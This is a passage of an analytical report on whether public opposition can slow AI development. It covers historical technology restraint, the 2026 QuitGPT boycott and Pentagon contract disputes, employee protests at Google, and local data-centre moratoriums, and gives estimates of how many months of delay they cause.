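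Both biases are real, and there is no way to tell which is larger. Maas's list also covers more than social pressure, including projects that governments dropped because of cost or bureaucratic rivalry. Some of the causes he gives are debatable. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to drivers who thought petrol cars were more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time could explain much of it.

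There is also some doubt about how tempting these technologies were, which AI Impacts considers the biggest weakness of its own evidence. Cleaner air from nuclear power would save many lives, but a utility can't charge for it. The group's third case was the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought the covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but it isn't clear that this would have earned the manufacturers more money. AI companies, in contrast, sell their products directly to customers.

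Comparing the same technology in different places avoids some of these problems. GM crops spread in the United States and stalled in Europe, and France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power while neighbouring Italy has no reactors. Opposition and national institutions clearly greatly affected where people used these technologies. But the companies and engineers could carry on elsewhere, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much opposition slowed the technologies worldwide.

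### How closely AI resembles these cases

The table compares the cases on five conditions that might make restraint easier or harder.

| Condition | GM crops in Europe | American nuclear power | Geoengineering tests | Heritable gene editing | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Ordinary crops | Coal and gas | Computer models | Embryo testing | Existing AI models |
| Military value | Little | Little for power stations | Little | Little | High |
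| Developers | A few large seed companies | Dozens of utilities | A few research groups | Many laboratories could try | A few leading companies |
| Visible accidents | None, but mad cow disease damaged trust | Three Mile Island | None | He's experiment | AI agents' attack on computer systems in 2026 |
| Who could veto a project | National governments and supermarkets | Federal regulators | Funders, advisers and the host country | Ethics boards, medical regulators and courts | Mainly the authorities that approve data centres |

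AI most resembles these technologies in having few leading developers, who need large, expensive facilities. In this it is closer to nuclear power than to gene editing, which a small laboratory can do. But anyone can recognise a reactor under construction, whereas a data centre training a new model may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine, as AI Impacts points out. Inspectors would need access to the company's records or computers to tell the difference.

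AI has also had visible accidents, but they have not had the effect Klee predicted. By late 2026, despite public hostility and the AI agents' attack, no American law had come close to halting AI development. When the Three Mile Island accident damaged the nuclear industry, that industry's customers were already cancelling orders, whereas AI companies' customers are still buying more.

AI resembles GM food less closely when it comes to substitutes. A British supermarket could replace GM soya with ordinary soya and lose almost nothing. If developers stopped training new AI models, a business could likewise keep using its present one, but it would lose the improvements it was expecting. If only some developers paused, its competitors might get better models from the others. Many people also already find AI useful, whereas few shoppers found GM tomato purée useful. In this respect AI is more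 like GM crops in the United States, which were already part of ordinary life when opposition began.

None of the four technologies had nearly as much military value as AI. Governments can still give up technologies with military value, as they did when they abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that Maas counts. But they often did so because of costs, treaties or an ally's protection, and public disapproval was seldom the main reason. A government that considers AI essential to its defence is more likely to overrule local opponents than one deciding whether to allow a new kind of maize.

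Opponents of AI also have fewer opportunities to block it. Five European governments could freeze approvals of GM crops because every new one needed permission, but American law does not require a developer to get permission before training a more capable model. Where officials do have to approve a technology, they tend to be cautious, because people blame them if they allow something harmful and rarely notice if they block something useful. AI Impacts suggests this explains how ethics boards came to prevent challenge trials despite the potential benefits. A licensing system for AI might have the same effect, but campaigners would first have to get one adopted.

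Maas adds that restraint has been easier when a technology's development was long and uncertain, with nothing to sell until it was finished. SCoPEx fits that description, and its funders had little to lose by giving up. AI developers can sell each new model and use the revenue to train the next. Restricting sales might therefore slow development, as it did when companies stopped building reactors, although AI Impacts is unsure how much developers need to deploy their models to improve them.

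How much restraint is needed also depends on the danger. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as risky as one, so a campaign that halves the number built roughly halves the risk. If a single powerful AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a norm as strong as the one against gene-editing babies might still fail, because it would take only one developer willing to break it, as He Jiankui did. Campaigners who want more time for safety research can accept a less effective norm, provided it holds back the most advanced developers and not just those most worried about their reputations.

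## Do AI companies change course under pressure from users and staff?

American developers can train a more capable AI model without anyone's permission, so people who want to restrain them have often tried to influence the companies directly. A company may give way if it fears losing customers, employees or its reputation, and several have done so since 2018. Their concessions limited who could use the technology or for what purposes, but there is no sign that any concession delayed a new model.

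### The boycott of ChatGPT

In early 2026, activists started QuitGPT, a campaign that urged people to stop using ChatGPT, cancel their subscriptions and tell others to do the same. The organisers' first complaints were mostly political. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a committee supporting President Trump, and the immigration agency ICE screened job applicants with a tool that ran on an OpenAI model, according to Geo.tv's *'QuitGPT' explained* (2026). The organisers also accused OpenAI's leaders of recklessness and blamed ChatGPT for mental-health crises. By February they claimed 700,000 supporters, Futurism reported, but nobody had confirmed how many of them had cancelled a subscription.

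The campaign grew much faster after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon refused, dropped the company on 27 February and labelled it a "supply chain risk". Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). OpenAI said it had ruled out the same uses, but the contract allowed "all lawful purposes". Much surveillance is lawful in the United States, where agencies can buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI.

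Within about a week, QuitGPT was claiming 2.5 million participants. According to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), this included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or only shared news of the boycott. Someone who posted about the boycott but kept paying OpenAI $20 a month therefore counted as a participant.

Independent data show a sharp reaction but a small loss of users. Uninstalls of the ChatGPT app in the US rose by 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February from the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis by the app-data firm Sensor Tower. Lee doesn't give the number of people involved. The number of Americans using the app fell by 13 per cent that Saturday. Some of that fall may have been an ordinary weekend lull, since daily use was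 only 2 per cent lower than a week earlier. Worldwide, use of the app rose by 3 per cent on the Monday.

The loss of revenue was probably small too. Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, imagined that 10 million people left, far more than the campaign claimed. If 5 per cent of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month, which over a year is about 0.4 per cent of the $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026. People who join a boycott may be more likely to have a subscription to cancel. But even if all 2.5 million participants had been paying customers and had all left, OpenAI would have lost only 2 per cent of that revenue.

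### What OpenAI conceded

OpenAI nevertheless responded within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out additional wording that the company published on 2 March. Under this wording, the military may not intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, even with data it has bought. Military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

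How much the revised agreement protects anyone depends on how a court would read "intentionally", since an agency might collect Americans' data while looking for something else. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the first version had left "legitimate questions unanswered" and that the new one addressed them, according to TechRadar. The Intercept (2026), however, wrote that the company's muddled explanations had only raised more questions. The two sides had not yet formally signed the change when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it.

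The timing suggests that the backlash caused the revision, but it doesn't show how much the boycott contributed. OpenAI was also facing criticism from its own staff and the press, and at least one senior employee resigned. The revision also conceded little, because by OpenAI's account the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. OpenAI kept the contract, and the new wording did not affect when it would train its next model.

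### Where the users went

Many of the people who left ChatGPT seem to have gone to Claude. Claude's app rose from 124th place in Apple's American app store in late January to first on 28 February. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, asked representative samples of American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. The share naming Claude rose from 3.0 per cent in early March to 4.4 per cent in mid-March, and was 4.3 per cent in early April. The increase is uncertain because only 50 to 90 people in each sample used Claude. It may also leave out the earliest switchers, since the first survey took place after the boycott had already spread. Epoch AI also didn't ask why people had chosen Claude.

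The users who switched to Anthropic rewarded it for refusing certain military uses, but they did almost nothing to slow AI development, because Anthropic also trains some of the most advanced models.

ChatGPT's market share was already falling before the boycott. Mint's *AI market rivalry is intensifying to threaten software services* (2026) put it at over 86 per cent in 2024 and about 64.5 per cent by early 2026, with Google's Gemini gaining the most. Sensor Tower figures in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) put ChatGPT at 46.4 per cent by the end of May, Gemini at 27.7 per cent and Claude at 10.3 per cent. The two sources may not measure the same thing, so the difference between their figures isn't a reliable estimate of how much share ChatGPT lost between early 2026 and the end of May.

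ChatGPT kept gaining users. It had more than 900 million weekly users in February and more than 1.2 billion by December, when OpenAI said that over 100 million people were paying for it (Mediasat, *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*, 2026). Some reports said the number of paying users had doubled since February, but the earlier count of 50 million left out business customers (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). With those 9 million customers included (IT之家, *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, 2026), the increase was about 70 per cent. It might have been slightly larger without the boycott.

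Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue. Both were earning roughly $5 billion a quarter around the start of 2026, but by late that year Anthropic was earning $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion. The boycott can explain very little of this. If the extra 1.3 per cent of American adults who took up Claude in March had all paid $20 a month, they would have added about $200 million a quarter, less than 2 per cent of Anthropic's growth. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, links OpenAI's later troubles to a model that customers didn't like. If so, OpenAI has more reason to fear releasing a weak model than signing an unpopular contract, which encourages it to develop better models faster.

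### Google's staff in 2018 and 2026

Employees won their best-known victory over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against it and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google chose not to renew the contract. It also published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

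The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, and by 2026 a version from the software company Palantir was helping soldiers identify targets. Google dropped its promise in February 2025, less than seven years after making it.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to repeat the victory in 2026. He recalls in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that he decided Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary engineers resigned but might listen to a few people it couldn't replace. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition to Dean within a day or two. Dean publicly backed Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, but Turner doubts that Dean used his influence to stop Google from making its own deal. Turner also sent DeepMind's chief executive a 25-page proposal for a contract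 with stricter limits, but nothing came of it.

On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees sent the chief executive a letter asking him to refuse all classified military work, according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. They argued that Google could not know how the military was using its models on secret networks. The next day, a news report revealed that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose" (Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*). The letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures. Google told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

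Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) gives several reasons why employees had lost influence. Layoffs had made them less secure, and managers hoped AI might replace some engineers. After Maven, Google had also closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff used to organise. Refusing the Pentagon's terms had also become riskier for the company, because its rivals had already accepted similar ones and the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing. By 1 May, the Pentagon had named eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

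Google also faced less public anger than OpenAI, although legal experts thought Google's contract was weaker. The contract says the models are not intended for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but the experts said this didn't bind the Pentagon. One DeepMind researcher suspected that Google was hoping people had moved on after the outcry over OpenAI. If so, the first company to break a norm may attract most of the blame and make it easier for others to follow.

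Several people then resigned. Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director left in June, the same month as Turner. The researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Liguori left mainly over military work, but she also told her colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions was "a terrible idea". There is no sign that these resignations changed the contract or slowed Google's research.

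### Facial recognition for the police

In June 2020, three large companies limited their sales of facial recognition within days of each other. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial-recognition software. Amazon banned the police from using its program, Rekognition, for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it. Critics had been building their case for some time, and in 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found that commercial programs misjudged the sex of up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women but less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Amazon had rejected similar demands from its employees in 2018 and its shareholders in 2019, and gave way only during the nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

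These limits proved more durable than Google's weapons pledge. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021, and in 2024 Microsoft barred American police departments from using its OpenAI service for facial recognition. Neither company gave up much revenue; one sheriff's office in Oregon, for example, had been paying Amazon about $7 a month.

The limits were also narrow. In 2023 IBM won a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics system that included face matching. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's Rekognition. Amazon replied that its ban still stood and that Rekognition could do many things besides compare faces. Police departments could also buy from Clearview AI, a smaller company with billions of photographs collected from the internet. Its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had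 run nearly a million searches. Police still had the technology even though the well-known companies had stayed out of the police market, and other developers kept improving it.

### Does stigma affect recruitment?

There is no good measure of whether stigma has changed who applies to AI companies, what they are paid or who leaves. To measure this, researchers would need to know how many people applied for similar jobs at several companies, and how many accepted offers, before and after one of them fell into disgrace. Companies rarely publish such figures. Salaries don't help much, because a company may pay a researcher more to make up for being unpopular or to outbid its rivals.

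Resignations are easier to see but hard to interpret. Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026, along with several other prominent researchers. Turner welcomed this as consistent with Dean's old pledge but acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon deal. A Fortune headline (2026) attributed DeepMind's troubles to stalled models, missed deadlines and burnout. Anyone counting protest resignations would have to guess whether to include Dean, whose departure probably mattered more to Google than dozens of others.

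Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, also mentions a wave of researchers who quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity. But people who worry about AI are often trying to make it safer, so their departures may do little to slow its development. When Turner resigned, Google lost a safety researcher and one of its most persistent internal critics, but its other projects could carry on as before.

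The number of people who resign or sign letters may understate how unhappy employees are. Liguori told the BBC that her colleagues were afraid of damaging their careers by speaking out, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google replied that it had channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

### Would sustained campaigns work better?

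Animal-welfare groups have won longer-lasting changes from companies, and some people who want safer AI have proposed copying their methods. The groups choose one company and make one demand, such as that it stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. If private talks fail, they advertise against the company and protest outside its restaurants until it agrees. Then they move on to its competitors, and later check that each company has kept its promise. McDonald's pledged in 2015 to switch to cage-free eggs in the United States within ten years, and finished early. The share of American laying hens living outside cages rose from less than a tenth in 2015 to about two-fifths in 2024, partly because of state laws.

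One-off protests like QuitGPT and the Maven petition might have achieved more with an organisation behind them. When Google dropped its weapons pledge, nobody was ready to penalise the company. But organised pressure works best when the demand is specific, the company can concede without giving up much, and it has a brand to protect. The Pentagon wording and the police bans fit these conditions well, whereas a demand to slow AI development meets only some of them.

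The biggest difference is cost. Agricultural economists estimated in 2015 that a cage-free egg cost about 2 cents more to produce. McDonald's was buying about 2 billion eggs a year in the United States, so its promise would cost around $40 million a year, or less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue. If OpenAI held back its next model for six months and lost a tenth of its sales as a result, it would lose $2 billion at its present revenue. In Alberto's scenario, 10 million people leaving would cost it only $60 million over the same period. About 330 million people, more than a quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users, would have to leave for a boycott to cost as much as the delay. The one-tenth figure is invented, but the true cost of a delay could well be higher if business customers moved to a rival with a better model.

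When an AI company slows down, its rivals can win more customers by continuing, so each company that agrees to slow down makes it more tempting for the others to refuse. Promises to buy cage-free eggs had the opposite effect. As more restaurant chains made them, farmers built more cage-free barns, which made it easier for the next chain to promise the same.

Campaigners could make a demand to slow down specific by asking a company not to start a training run above a certain size before a certain date. Compliance could be hard to check, though, and the company might still make its models more capable by improving its algorithms.

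AI companies have brands to protect, as OpenAI's quick response to the Pentagon backlash showed. That makes smaller demands more promising, such as letting outside experts test each model before its release. A 30-day test might delay a release by a month, but the company could train the next model in the meantime. The test would therefore slow development only if a bad result could stop the work.

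Campaigners could also ask one company after another, as animal-welfare groups do, for the promise that the hunger striker Michaël Trazzi sought from Google DeepMind: to slow down if the other important developers do too. But nothing would slow down until every important developer had signed, and the last one would have the most to gain from refusing.

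## Has opposition to data centres slowed AI?

In 2026, Americans who didn't want a data centre nearby stopped many projects, but by December they had probably delayed AI by no more than about a month. Their campaigns were the largest test so far of whether social pressure can slow AI. AI developers train and run their models in data centres, which need a large plot of land and, at the biggest sites, as much electricity as a city. Even a company that refuses to slow down for its users or staff may have to wait for permission to build one. A local council usually decides whether a data centre can go on farmland, a state agency issues permits for its gas turbines, and a utility connects it to the grid. Opponents pressed officials to say no, and several candidates for governor won after promising to pause more projects.

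### How a complaint becomes a legal pause

Opposition often starts with one project. Residents of Aurora, next to Denver, spent months objecting to Trident, a data centre that would have used 500 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. The city council twice rejected a moratorium, a legal pause that usually stops officials from accepting or approving new applications. On 23 November it passed one, which stopped reviews of applications across much of the city until September 2027, or until the council has written new rules. The developer, Vantage, abandoned Trident the same evening. But hours before the moratorium took effect, Microsoft applied to build a data centre nearby with about a quarter of Trident's floor space, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026).

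Councils can close that loophole by including applications that developers have already filed. Oldham County in Kentucky did so, and a company that had applied to build a 100-megawatt data centre gave up, according to the law firm Troutman (2026).

Estimates of the number of local restrictions vary widely. Troutman put the number at more than 100 in May. Heatmap, a climate news outlet, counted more than 530 in August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis later counted more than 300 moratoriums, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). Some of the difference arises because councils passed new restrictions all year, and some because Heatmap includes any county or town that has restricted construction, while SemiAnalysis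 mainly counts temporary pauses.

A governor can pause far more construction than a town council can. In June, New York's legislature passed a bill covering data centres that use more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul instead issued a narrower order in July, which pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres above 50 megawatts, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. The order exempts applications the state had already accepted as complete. In December, a bill with strict rules for data centres was on its way to Hochul, and some lawmakers thought the pause was too weak, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026). Before New York acted, Maine's legislature passed a bill to pause permits, but the governor vetoed it because it didn't exempt one popular project.

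In Texas, one of the fastest-growing markets for data centres, Governor Greg Abbott stopped new connections to the state's grid in August and ordered an audit of the projects waiting to connect. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. After campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through, the agency suspended those permits and shut down the automated system that had issued them, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

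The Texas permit pause lasted less than eight weeks. Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November, and ten days later his office told the agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information about the projects' effects on communities. The agency resumed reviewing permits and soon approved one for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The grid operator's full findings were not due until 10 December. Abbott's successor, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January. A governor can impose or lift such a pause quickly because neither step needs the legislature's consent.

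### Objections to bills, water and noise

Heatmap asked voters the same question about a data centre near their home four times in a year. The table combines Heatmap's results as reported in NationofChange and *Local Data Centers Face Opposition, New Surveys Show*.

| Poll | Support | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 43% | 42% | 24% |
| February 2026 | 27% | 51% | 37% |
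| May 2026 | 21% | about 70% | 54% |
| August 2026 | 15% | 75% | 61% |

Opposition to data centres rose by 33 percentage points among voters. Support also fell, so voters went from an even split to opposing them by 60 points. The margin was 43 points among Republicans and 75 among Democrats.

Most of the opposition is about living near a data centre. Between January and August 2026, the share of Americans who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 to 54 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026). The share who thought they were bad for home energy costs rose from 38 to 50 per cent, and for the quality of life nearby from 30 to 49 per cent.

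The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to a local data centre rose from 49 to 61 per cent between the spring and the summer, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country stayed at about 40 per cent. People who used AI almost every day were much more optimistic about it than people who never used it, but the two groups opposed a local data centre at similar rates, 60 and 64 per cent respectively.

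People's views on data centres are partly linked to their views on AI. CBS News's *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* describes an exit poll in which voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. But a large majority of people had considered at least five factors, according to the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, which asked about AI development, quality of life, the local economy, the environment and local resources.

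These motives matter because a developer can meet many of the objections and still build. In 2024, regulators and grid planners in seven eastern and midwestern states approved 130 transmission projects whose only purpose was to connect data centres. The projects cost about $4.3 billion, and ordinary customers shared more than 95 per cent of the cost, according to an analysis by the Union of Concerned Scientists cited by NationofChange. A state could make data-centre companies pay instead, which might satisfy residents worried about their bills but would do little to delay companies that can easily afford it.

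The industry has started to offer such concessions. Shortly after the November elections, a group whose members include Vantage published a "Good Actor Pledge" to pay for its own power, use less water and be open with communities, according to WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026). Opponents who want to protect farmland, or who want AI to slow down, have less to gain from the pledge.

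### The November votes

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured restrictions in 40 of them (Bonatesta, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, 2026). Early reports gave lower totals because officials were still counting votes. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) gave "at least 33". Hatfield's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) gives at least 38, but that figure is for places, not measures.

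Only half of the 40 wins imposed a ban or a pause. Voters approved five complete bans, 12 partial ones and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the other measures were non-binding votes on whether people liked data centres. The rest mostly dealt with zoning or required voters to approve large projects. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that some restrictions apply only to data centres above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts, and that state law often protects projects already approved.

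Opponents of a data centre can win a vote and still not get a pause. People in Sprigg Township, Ohio, had spent most of the year trying to stop an Amazon data centre. On 3 November they voted to give the township zoning powers, and at the next meeting they asked its trustees to use them to impose a one-year moratorium. The trustees took no action. Amazon had already told officials that it would seek permission to keep building under the new rules, according to WCPO's *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting* (2026).

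The local votes directly affected at least 1.6 to 1.9 gigawatts of planned capacity, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data-centre projects. Most of that is probably a 1.4-gigawatt Meta campus in Piqua, Ohio, where voters also removed the mayor and two other commissioners. Those removals may influence officials elsewhere when developers ask for their approval.

Opponents of data centres won 46 of the first 47 ballot measures in 2026, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). They lost the next two in December, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved measures to finance a $6.6 billion data centre, with about 65 per cent in favour. Only about 1,000 people voted, and construction had already begun. *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Arkansas Advocate, 2026) reports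 that the developer had given $150,000 to the local schools, which one opponent thought had helped to win people over. In the same week as the Clarksville vote, a county board in Virginia turned down a data centre for the first time.

The elections for governor could affect much more capacity. Cleanview found that nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed a pause or promised one. Those states have 158.6 gigawatts of planned data centres, 41 per cent of the national total, with more than half of it in Texas. It is hard to know how much data centres influenced the results. CBS News reported that most voters who opposed them backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed them and still voted for their own party.

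New Mexico shows how quickly politicians' views can change. When four Democratic legislators proposed a statewide moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By December the incoming governor, Deb Haaland, had promised to order a pause on her first day, and legislators were drafting one that might last 18 months. Even the chair of the House budget committee, who had helped bring a huge data-centre campus for OpenAI and Oracle to the state, now supported a moratorium. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that one of the original sponsors fears these new allies will weaken the rules that follow. This resembles the tipping point that Finnemore and Sikkink described, where people begin to adopt a norm because others have. But the norm in New Mexico concerns where and how companies build data centres, not how fast they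 develop AI.

### Three measures of the damage

Three widely quoted figures give very different impressions of what opponents have achieved. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that the research firm Relae counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, and valued them at an estimated $64 billion. SemiAnalysis checked individual projects against local moratoriums and New York's pause, and expected delays at only three, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts, compared with the 38 gigawatts it expects to open in 2027. Cleanview's figure of 41 per cent suggests that nearly half of the industry's plans are at risk.

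| Source | Figure | Projects it describes | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relae | $64 billion stopped in three months | Mostly proposals without full approval | The developer may build elsewhere |
| SemiAnalysis | 2.3 gigawatts likely to be late | Projects with a site and a schedule | It omits the Texas pause and projects that opponents deterred |
| Cleanview | 158.6 gigawatts, or 41% of plans | Planned projects in nine states | Pauses may be short, and developers won't build everything they plan |

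All three can be right because they describe projects at different stages. A developer can announce a data centre before it has permits, power or money, and opponents are most effective at this stage. Local governments rejected seven of Relae's 16 projects and used zoning to ban four, and developers withdrew the other five. The capacity that SemiAnalysis expects in 2027 is much further along. Construction has begun on 22 gigawatts of it, and most of the remaining 16 is financed and has site work under way. A freeze on new applications doesn't stop these projects.

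If Cleanview's 158.6 gigawatts is 41 per cent of the total, developers have plans for about 387 gigawatts, ten times what SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027. They are unlikely to build it all soon. SemiAnalysis estimates that new power plants add barely 15 gigawatts of reliable capacity to the grid each year. At that rate, supplying 387 gigawatts would take about 26 years, even if data centres got all the new capacity. Developers can build their own gas plants, but these need air permits, which governors can often delay.

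The dollar figures are even harder to interpret. Clarksville authorised up to $55 billion in bonds for a project that its developer values at $6.6 billion. Trackers also count different things. Heatmap had found more than $260 billion in cancelled projects by October 2026, according to Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026). Data Center Watch reported $130 billion for the first three months of the year, but *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) explains that this includes projects that were delayed rather than cancelled. None of these totals measures how much computing capacity AI developers lost. At illustrative costs of $40 billion a gigawatt with chips and about $12 billion for the buildings alone, Relae's $64 billion could represent either 1.6 gigawatts or more than five, depending on which cost developers quoted.

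### Why so many moratoriums miss

A moratorium delays a data centre only if it covers the site, is in force when the developer needs approval, lasts longer than the project's other delays, and leaves the developer no way around it. About 20 gigawatts of planned capacity is in places with local moratoriums, but SemiAnalysis expects them to delay only about 1.5 gigawatts. New York's pause adds another 0.8 gigawatts to the expected delays.

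The 45 moratoriums in Michigan affect almost none of the state's planned data-centre capacity. A Google campus there is on land that already has the right zoning. Brownsville, Texas, removed the land for SpaceX's planned site from its city limits, so the city's moratorium doesn't apply there. Opponents did better in Pennsylvania, where a township passed its moratorium before the developer NorthPoint had applied for the exception it needed. That pushed local approval into 2027, but NorthPoint hasn't given up, according to Tom's Hardware.

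Many data centres would be late even if nobody opposed them. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late. If a developer has to wait a year for transformers, a six-month moratorium during that year adds no further delay. The tracker that Axios cites listed only nine outright cancellations by February.

Analysts disagree about how far behind schedule the industry is. Futurism's *Cancel Culture* reports that companies had started building only 6.3 of the 21.5 gigawatts they had announced for 2027, and attributes this to a shortage of imported electrical parts. SemiAnalysis puts the amount under construction for that year at 22 gigawatts. The two counts may date from different months, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. In an earlier post, SemiAnalysis dismissed claims that half of the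 data centres due in 2026 were late. It said that it reviews every site dozens of times a year, and that its forecast for the largest cloud companies' own sites had changed by only about 1 per cent in six months.

SemiAnalysis's method is better for measuring delays, because it checks whether a restriction affects a particular project. But it can't detect data centres that developers never proposed for fear of protests. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026, and some organised in response to only a rumour. A journalist from The Economist who visited Michigan and Ohio thought this deterrent was the bigger risk to the industry, though he guessed it would affect where companies build more than whether they build. Any effect on how much gets built overall would probably appear after 2027, among sites where construction hasn't begun.

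### From lost capacity to lost time

If data-centre capacity doubles every year, it grows by about 6 per cent a month. A 6 per cent shortfall therefore sets the industry back by about one month. The general formula is:

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − shortfall))

SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts of capacity to open in 2027 and 2.3 gigawatts to be late, a shortfall of 2.3 ÷ 38, or about 6 per cent. Making up that shortfall takes log₂(1 ÷ 0.94) doublings of capacity, or about 0.09. If capacity doubles every 12 months, the delay is about 1.1 months.

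This estimate is probably too high. The 38 gigawatts appears to be new capacity, since all of it is still under construction or in preparation, and AI developers will also have the data centres already running. If those 38 gigawatts double total capacity during 2027, it will reach 76 gigawatts by the end of the year. The missing 2.3 gigawatts would then be only 3 per cent of the total, and the delay would be about two weeks.

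The same formula shows how much more opponents would need to achieve. The last column of the table assumes 50 per cent leakage, meaning developers replace half of the lost capacity elsewhere.

| Shortfall in capacity | Delay with no leakage | Delay with 50% leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5 months | 0.3 months |
| 6% | 1.1 months | 0.5 months |
| 20% | 3.9 months | 1.8 months |
| 41% | 9.1 months | 4.0 months |

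The last row is an extreme case because it assumes that developers would otherwise have built everything they planned, and that the nine governors block all of it in their states. Most of the governors have promised to pause construction only until their states adopt new rules, and the pauses are less likely to affect the 56.7 gigawatts already under construction nationwide. But the pauses could last longer than the governors expect. Hinojosa has promised to keep hers until Texas passes new laws, and Republicans still control the state Senate, so a deadlock could prolong it.

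Opponents gain less time from each blocked data centre when the industry is growing quickly. If capacity took two years to double, the same shortfall would cause twice the delay. The delay ends when the late projects open, unless other projects have fallen behind in the meantime.

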